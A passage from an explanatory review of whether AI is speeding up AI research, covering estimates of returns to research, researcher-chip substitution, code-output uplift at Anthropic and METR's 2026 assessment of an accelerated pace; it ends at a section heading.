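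The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software rather than more computing power. He infers from how long METR's test tasks take people that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45. This assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the lengths of AI research tasks vary in much the same way as those of METR's tasks. The first assumption would fail if a short task required unusual judgement that AI lacks.

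Both central estimates are above one, but both are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges in the literature, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.45 and 2.52 for efficiency returns and between 0.60 and 8.22 for capability returns.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
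| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from distributions Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Other distributions would give a different share, even if nothing about AI changed. He adds that the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model were exactly right.

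The draws are more useful for showing which measurement matters most. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency was growing would remove 45 percent of the variation in whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of this growth range from 0.09 a year, in a study that leaves out gains that depend on scale, to 1.17. At 0.09, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, far too low for acceleration.

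The model also omits things that could change the answer in either direction. It leaves out the chips used for experiments, which may be one of the main bottlenecks. People always do some of the tasks in the model, so it can't describe full automation. If AI became better than any person at choosing what to research, that would appear in the model only as greater efficiency on one task, but this kind of judgement is central to other forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's.

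### Where the value of r comes from

Everything in the basic model depends on r, but nobody has observed AI doing research on a fixed number of chips. Researchers estimate r from the past instead. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain the simplest method, which assumes a *balanced growth path*, a period when research effort and efficiency each grow at a constant rate. If the growth rate of efficiency is constant, R^λ A^(−β) must be constant too. The growth of effort multiplied by λ must then equal the growth of efficiency multiplied by β, which gives

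r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli, for example, divides 0.92 by 0.86. Other researchers use statistical methods that don't require constant growth rates, but they also compare efficiency with effort over time. The best-known estimates for AI come from computer vision (programs that recognise images) and language models. The language-model figure below comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The table also includes chess programs, which have a long record of measurable progress.

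| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
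| Computer vision, adjusted for fixed hardware and other changes | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The ranges are of different kinds. The chess range is a 95 percent interval that Tadepalli calculated from a standard error, the first range for computer vision covers 90 percent, and Forethought chose the bounds in the last row by judgement. Forethought also cites central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below one.

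The ranges also leave out some uncertainty about whose effort to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that, for chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. A small group at the frontier can grow much faster than the whole field. If efficiency grows by 60 percent a year, the field by 40 percent and the frontier group by 100 percent, r is 1.5 when counting the whole field and 0.6 when counting only the frontier group.

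Measuring r while a field is expanding unusually fast can produce an even larger error. Suppose the true r is 1.5, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. Research effort has long grown by 20 percent a year and efficiency by 30 percent. Then the growth of effort jumps to 80 percent. Efficiency will eventually grow by 120 percent a year, but in the first year it grows by only about 36 percent (all these rates are continuously compounded). Dividing that year's efficiency growth by its effort growth would give an r of 0.45. Leading AI labs have added staff very quickly since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so estimates of r from this period may be too low for the same reason.

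Erdil and colleagues also report a more basic problem. Often, no measure of research effort makes the equation fit the data significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that effort has no effect. Research clearly does matter, so the more likely explanation is that effort and efficiency both rose too smoothly for the data to reveal how one affects the other. Haavelmo warned of this problem when inputs follow fixed paths over time.

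The simple ratio attributes all of the progress to growth in staff, but computing power has been rising too. Suppose that staff and chips for experiments each grow by 60 percent a year and contribute equally to research effort, while efficiency grows by 90 percent. The ratio then gives an r of 1.5. If the number of chips stops growing and AI replaces the staff, each one percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by only half a percent, so the effective r is 0.75 and progress slows. For this reason, Forethought's earlier paper lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. More efficient algorithms also make experiments less compute-intensive, which might offset some of the loss.

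Forethought's later paper shows how much judgement it takes to apply the historical figure to new conditions. It starts with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and makes these changes:

| Reason for the change | r after the change |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve AI after its main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
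| Researchers can no longer pick the easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each step has a reason, but the adjustments first nearly triple r and then cut it by more than two thirds. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two studies of image recognition efficiency, one of which found that efficiency doubled every 9 months and the other every 16. Without that cut, the final figure would be above 2.

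Researchers estimate r from historical trends, so it is a reduced-form estimate even though it looks like a structural parameter in the equation. They then assume that it will stay the same, or change in a way they can guess, once AI does the work. The form of the equation is also an assumption. Ord shows that if the speed of progress were proportional to A × log A instead of a power of A, growth would accelerate forever without becoming infinite. A short stretch of past data could fit either form.

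A structural model of takeoff therefore still faces the problem of out-of-sample validity, but it makes the problem more specific by showing which ratio has to hold and what has to stay the same. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about r rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. For example, a lab could give similar research teams different numbers of chips to begin separating the effects of researchers and chips, which have grown together.

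## What does a measured speedup imply for the pace of AI progress?

If researchers write code four times as fast, AI progress does not become four times as fast, because coding is only part of their job and a lab also needs chips for experiments. The extra research then has to produce better algorithms, and those have to produce more capable models. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Trials of coding tools measure only how productive AI is at the tasks it performs.

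### From coding to the whole job

If a researcher spends 40 percent of the week coding and AI makes that part four times as fast, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of a week, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still fill 0.6 of a week, so no coding speedup can raise output by more than a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, as long as the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work.

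Most of that gain comes early. After the first fourfold speedup, coding fills only a seventh of the researcher's time, so a second one adds 12 percent. Large differences between people also shrink when measured across the whole job. METR estimated that Claude Code reduced the time seven of its staff needed for the tasks they gave it by factors ranging from 1.5 to 13. If such tasks had filled 40 percent of everyone's time before they used Claude Code, the speedup across the whole job would range only from 1.15-fold to 1.59-fold.

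But researchers don't have to keep the same mix. When code becomes cheap, they may write more of it, for example by testing ten ideas crudely where they used to think hard about one. How much this helps depends on how well extra code can replace other work, which is again a matter of the elasticity of substitution, σ. If coding took a share *s* of the researcher's time before AI and is now *g* times as fast, and the researcher divides the week in the best way, output rises by a factor of

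(s × g^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)).

With *s* at 40 percent, this gives:

| σ between code and other work | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 1.74 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.20 | No limit |

The 1.67 limit is therefore the most pessimistic case. The value of σ moderately affects the implied pace of AI progress for a fourfold speedup, but almost entirely determines it for a very large one.

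### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa ran this model in reverse to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing, given the company's report that they were merging eight times as much code per person as before 2025. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI had not sped up the other half, and that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one. If σ is 1, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

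The implied speedup in AI progress hardly depends on σ here, although it depends heavily on σ in the table above. If σ is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by cutting it from 50 to 17 percent of their week, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If σ is 2, they increase coding to 83 percent of their week and need to code only 4.8 times as fast. Both cases imply about the same overall speedup because the larger coding speedup applies to a smaller share of the work.

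| σ | Uplift if people code 8 times as fast | Uplift if people produce 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 |

So the amount of code is a better guide to research output than coding speed is, because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. The near-exact cancellation is partly luck, since it is closest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold and gets less exact further from that. Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out a fixed mix of work, under which code output could at most have doubled.

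The inference depends on assumptions about the code. AI probably helps most with routine code, where mistakes matter less. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also writes longer code. Kwa adjusts for this using a rough figure from METR's first trial, 1.83 times the old length, which leaves real output at 4.4 times its old level and the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

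Nate Rush, who also works at METR, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and that about half of it might be worth very little. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.58, close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55. Rush also questions whose work the eightfold figure describes, since it is a mean over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months and could include many people who don't do research.

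Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this, because it depends on what the code is for. Measuring something other than lines of code would help. Epoch AI looked at changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed code, that person's work was estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. Wordy code doesn't inflate these estimates, but work that nobody needed still counts in full.

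Kwa's argument also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. If they write more code because coding with AI is fun, the amount they write no longer shows how much the code is worth to them. This is a concern because developers in METR's first trial often used AI when it slowed them down.

### Adding the chips

Research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour, so even a reliable figure for researchers' output would not give the gain in research effort. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers get 2.83 times as much done with the same number of chips, research speeds up only 1.77-fold. To double research speed, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement,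 in the system card for Mythos Preview, that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress.

Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is one. If researchers become one percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. This can be checked against company records. When σ is above one, the two are *substitutes*, and clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below one, they are *complements*, and additional researchers soon run out of experiments to learn from.

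Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Comparing computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power gave a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments at the scale of the latest models, σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

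The same records can support opposite conclusions about whether computing replaces people, because the price of computing depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a unit of computing power falls to a tenth of its earlier price, while the latest models need 100 times as much computing power. An experiment at full scale then costs ten times as much as before. Either way, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests that they were using it to replace people if computing power was getting cheaper, but that they couldn't manage without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

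The first version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have made no difference, and it changed the answer completely. The first result is also less stable than the second. It falls from above one to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently.

The data are weak in any case. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. They admit that this effectively holds constant the number of full-scale experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The results would be biased if the true ratio changed over the decade,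 but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

Modellers lack a good estimate of σ between tasks. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth usually set it at 0.5 to 0.67, drawing on evidence about how labour and capital replace each other across whole economies. No one knows whether that range applies to AI labs.

How much does the uncertainty matter? Assume, for illustration, that labour accounts for a third of research effort and that the number of chips is fixed. If AI makes researchers *u* times as productive, research effort rises by a factor of

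(u^((σ−1)/σ) / 3 + 2/3)^(σ/(σ−1)).

| σ between researchers and chips | Researchers 1.43 times as productive | Researchers 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 4.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.14 | 20 |

The value of σ barely matters for an uplift of 1.43 unless σ is close to zero. If researchers became 100 times as productive, which is nearer to what people imagine during a takeoff, research effort could rise by half or 20-fold, depending on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below one, chips eventually limit research so much that progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

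History may also be a poor guide to σ. Whitfill and Wu's result does not depend on how well people predict the results of large experiments from small ones, as long as that skill stays constant. Automated researchers might be much better at this, and would then need fewer full-scale experiments than the records from 2014 to 2024 suggest.

### From research effort to better models

If σ is one, the original fourfold coding speedup amounts to about 13 percent more research effort. At first, algorithms would improve at most 13 percent faster, or about 7 percent faster if people duplicate one another's work as much as in the earlier example (λ = 0.6). Forethought assumes that about half of the improvement in AI models comes from growth in computing power, and faster coding does not add chips. The models would therefore improve only about 4 to 6 percent faster.

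Growth would also drift back to its old rate unless AI kept getting more helpful, because ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If the returns to research are about one, algorithmic efficiency would end up 13 percent higher than without AI. When efficiency is tripling every year, that is a lead of about 40 days.

These illustrative calculations cover a single jump in coding speed, with no feedback. In reality, AI keeps improving, and each improvement helps produce the next. Whether that feedback can sustain itself depends on how much research effort each improvement adds.

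### When one elasticity is enough

With the approach in Chetty's 2009 review, we can answer this question by measuring only the elasticities it depends on, without a complete model of AI research that includes σ, the share of every task and much else. Each of these elasticities is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once we have measured it, the details behind it no longer matter for that question.

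With a tax of 2 per unit, the monopolist from the earlier example sells four units and the government collects 8. Each extra unit of tax reduces sales by half a unit. If the government raises the tax slightly, it gains 4 per unit of tax from the sales that remain and loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the sales that disappear, so revenue rises at a rate of 3. To calculate this, the official needs to know only current sales and how they respond to the tax.

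This works only for small changes. If the tax rose from 2 to 8, the firm would sell a single unit and revenue would stay at 8, whereas extrapolating at a rate of 3 would give an increase of 18. The official's two numbers were correct, but they described the response only near a tax of 2, and predicting the effect of a large increase requires the whole curve.

A suitable small question for AI is whether a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency now raises the speed of further gains by more than one percent. If it does, the gains themselves are accelerating progress, at least for now. Cunningham and colleagues want to measure this response directly. Tadepalli's model of research tasks requires more assumptions, but it makes better use of historical data.

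### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities, one for each step of the feedback loop. Acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Efficiency, staff at leading labs, and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimated returns to research are about one.

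They estimate how capability responds to efficiency from how ECI scores rise with the computing power used in training. The elasticity is about 6.5, so doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same amount. This may not hold, because they also cite evidence that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones.

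Nobody has measured how much research effort responds to capability, so the researchers calculate how large the response would have to be for each doubling of efficiency to lead to another. The answer is 1/6.5, which gives the threshold of about 15 percent per ECI point. (This percentage and those below are continuously compounded.) At that threshold, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which doubles research effort, and the extra effort doubles efficiency again.

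They estimate 9 percent per point by taking the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and spreading it over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that 3.7 Sonnet gave no uplift, because studies had not yet shown a clear benefit when it came out. The reported uplift doesn't quite match the endpoint, because the staff were describing a different model, Mythos Preview.

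At 9 percent per point, the loop has a strength of 0.56. A doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to 0.32 of one, and so on. If the strength never changed, an initial doubling would lead to about 2.3 doublings in all. Feedback below the threshold can therefore add a lot to the progress from new staff and chips, but it fades once the numbers of staff and chips stop growing.

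Two of the coauthors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described the calibration in a note for METR (2026) as "very loose". They consider the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model, and they don't think the evidence rules out a rapid and extended acceleration. A few changes to the sums show why:

| Illustrative assumption | Extra research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
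|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain spread over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| The whole gain came over the last 8 points | 17% | 1.13 |
| Both of these changes | 6% | 0.38 |
| Uplift is 2.5, as Kwa estimates, not 4 | 6% | 0.37 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 1.18 |

The correction for labour is the best supported. Staff reported how much more they got done themselves, but the estimate of returns to research counts chips as part of research effort, so the uplift should count only in proportion to labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks, but they don't adjust the 9 percent. They also cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

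An input's share of costs can be used to estimate its elasticity if companies spend their money well. If an extra dollar achieved more when spent on researchers than on chips, a company would hire more researchers until it achieved the same on either. At that point, if researchers make up a third of the budget, one percent more researchers costs a third of a percent of the budget and adds a third of a percent to research effort. Companies may misjudge how useful each input is, in which case the share reflects only what they believe.

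The last row of the table, by contrast, assumes faster growth, which lowers the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues took their growth rate of threefold a year from a study of the first stage of training, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, the tenfold estimate implies returns to research of about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7 percent per point, so 9 percent would exceed it. If labour is only a third of research effort, though, the loop would still fall well short of the threshold.

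### The average and the margin

The 17 percent row uses the same survey answer and models as the 9 percent row and differs only in when the gain arrived. If AI barely helped researchers over the first eight points and made them four times as productive over the next eight, the average would still be 9 percent per point. But the test depends on how much the next point will add, so someone relying on the average would miss that the loop had already crossed the threshold.

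It is plausible that later gains in capability help more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. More than half of the growth in Anthropic's merged code, measured in logarithms, came in the first half of 2026. If fewer than nine of the 16 points came in that time, the latest points added more code than the average one. But late gains alone aren't enough to pass the test. If labour is a third of research effort, passing would require the whole fourfold gain to have come within about the last three points.

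The latest gain is hard to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose one extra point raises the true uplift from 4 to 4.6, a gain of 15 percent. If each survey can be off by 10 percent in either direction, the apparent change could be anything from a 6 percent fall to a 41 percent rise. Spreading the comparison over 16 points makes these errors matter much less, but it also hides any recent change. METR's pilot, which gave people either a newer or an older Claude model, comes closer to measuring the marginal gain, though only for one task.

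Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method that needs no survey. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running AI imply that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If a lab spends a tenth of its research budget on running them, each point adds a tenth of that, or 1.5 to 3 percent, to research effort. For each point to add 15 percent, the lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget this way. The labs don't publish this share, and the studies behind the trade-off are out of date, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the gain per point could rise severalfold if a lab moved money from other uses into running AI, even if the AI itself didn't change.

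Passing the test would not by itself mean a fast takeoff. Suppose the strength of the loop stayed at 1.13, efficiency tripled in the first year, and ideas got harder to find at the same rate as in the earlier table of doublings. Each doubling would take about 4 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take about 63 months, compared with 76 months if the strength were exactly one. A much faster takeoff would need a higher starting speed or a loop that kept getting stronger. We cannot tell from an elasticity measured at one moment whether the loop will keep getting stronger, just as the official could not tell from two numbers that revenue would peak at a tax of 5.

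## Has AI progress already sped up, and is AI the cause?

If AI helps researchers at the leading labs as much as they think it does, the labs' models should be improving faster than before. Outsiders can usually judge this only from released models, but from August to October 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a program or an AI model can grade.

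### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

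The main public estimate of how much AI progress has sped up uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also relied on evidence it could not publish when it concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Most but not all of the team agreed with this conclusion, and METR said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

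Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the omissions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the omissions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Readers can examine the AECI trend themselves, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for most of the rest.

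### How to estimate a break in a trend

The simplest method is to fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. If *t* is time and *T* is the date of the break, the equations are:

before the break: score = a + b × t

after the break: score = a + b × t + c × (t − T)

The old pace is b, the new pace is b + c, and the acceleration is (b + c)/b. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year. With an acceleration of 1.9, the old pace must have been about 15 points a year.

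METR's confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choices an analyst makes before fitting the lines, such as which earlier period to compare with. Suppose scores rose by 18 points in one year and 12 in the next, then by 29 in the year after the break. Progress in the last year was then 1.9 times as fast as the average of the first two years, 2.4 times as fast as the second alone, and 1.6 times as fast as the first alone. METR listed an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high.

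How the break date is chosen also matters, because an analyst who picks the date where the line on a chart seems to bend most will tend to find a bend even in noise.

The equations also assume that the pace changed and that there was no sudden jump. Suppose a lab's scores keep rising by 15 points a year, but one year it releases an unusually large model that adds a one-time gain of 10 points. Unless the analyst allows for a jump, that year's 25-point rise looks like a 1.7-fold acceleration, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

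A one-time jump is a realistic possibility because Anthropic's Mythos models scored much higher than the ones before them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay fitted both a jump and a change in pace to METR's chart, the acceleration was 1.63, or 1.69 if the pace changed ten weeks after the jump. So a jump may explain part of the 1.9, but probably not all of it.

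The index itself causes more trouble, because anyone who builds one has to decide how much harder one task is than another. METR's time horizon has the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a lab's models made the first gain in one year and the second in the next, the time horizon would show a steady growth rate, while a scale based on difficulty would show a speedup.

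For AECI, METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1, a barely noticeable change, to 2.9, nearly a tripling. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. But all the estimates are above one, so something probably did speed up.

METR also estimated the acceleration using models from all developers and found only a 1.4-fold increase. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been faster than its own index suggests, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is presumably the misleading figure. Tuning to a benchmark means training on similar problems, which can raise a model's score without improving its other work as much. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark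 Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's caution that such tuning could also affect Anthropic's own scores.

Some errors could go the other way. Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on more and more benchmarks, so further improvement hardly raises their scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update from later in November, also concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. People also design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. As dprkay suggests, this might make an index rise in a straight line whatever the underlying trend.

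Even a perfect index of these benchmarks would cover only some kinds of work. METR warned that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Much of AI research is messy in this sense, including choosing which experiment to run next.

### An earlier break, without much help from AI

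AI progress had seemed to speed up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests four measures for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. Three of the four had sped up since 2023.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than asking which curve best fits all the data. In some versions of the test, Epoch AI also smoothed scores between releases, because a lab that releases models more often can otherwise appear to progress faster.

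For the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. They started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

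WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break in the trend. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Labs train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, so these models should improve most in those fields.

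This acceleration began in 2024, when AI agents could do little to help researchers. So people can speed up progress two- or threefold by inventing a better training method. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist asked in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) whether the same thing had happened again at a different company.

In ordinary ECI scores, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance were speeding up the field a second time, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each lab seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may have got its gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

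This is a good objection because it uses the difference in timing to check the cause, much as economists compare regions that adopt a policy in different years. It isn't decisive, though. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the bend, so the explanation works only if Anthropic's reinforcement learning did not become large enough to matter until later that year. Both labs' scores are also sparse and noisy, and similar changes in pace can have different causes.

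The comparison also shows how an industry-wide trend can mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, growth in their combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This didn't require either company to grow faster. Progress in the best AI model's capabilities can likewise speed up when a faster-improving lab takes the lead.

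If reinforcement learning did cause the acceleration, the faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of labs' computing budgets. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of the computing power used for training and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share would rise to 3 percent, then 11, then 37, and would have to pass 100 percent in the fourth year. Once it reaches that limit, it can grow only as fast as the total. By dprkay's guess, the share may already be too high to double again.

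### Separating AI from everything else

Anthropic hired researchers, bought chips, changed its training methods and gave its staff better AI, all at about the same time. The estimated break shows that the pace of progress changed, but not which of these caused the change. Haavelmo warned about this problem with inputs that rise together, and a more precise estimate of the break would not solve it.

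METR tried to separate the causes using internal records and interviews. It could check computing power most directly, and it concluded with confidence that training computation was growing no faster than before, so that growth could not explain a change in pace.

Hiring was harder to rule out as a cause of the speedup, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. A third favoured an explanation that appears in the public version only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

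METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that share implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

Other evidence fits the first half of this judgement. In METR's first trial, early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down, so it would be surprising if AI had doubled the pace of research by that autumn. Anthropic also looked into the gains that came with Mythos Preview and attributed those it could identify to human research, not AI assistance.

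Most of the evidence for the 80 percent figure is not public. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, and EconoTimes reports that METR said it lacked decisive evidence about AI's role. METR saw far more than anyone else outside the company and had no obvious motive to exaggerate, so the estimate deserves some weight. But it's a subjective guess by a small team, and nobody else can check the reasoning behind it.

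The remaining public evidence is mostly staff opinion. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

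### Anthropic's own estimate and its threshold

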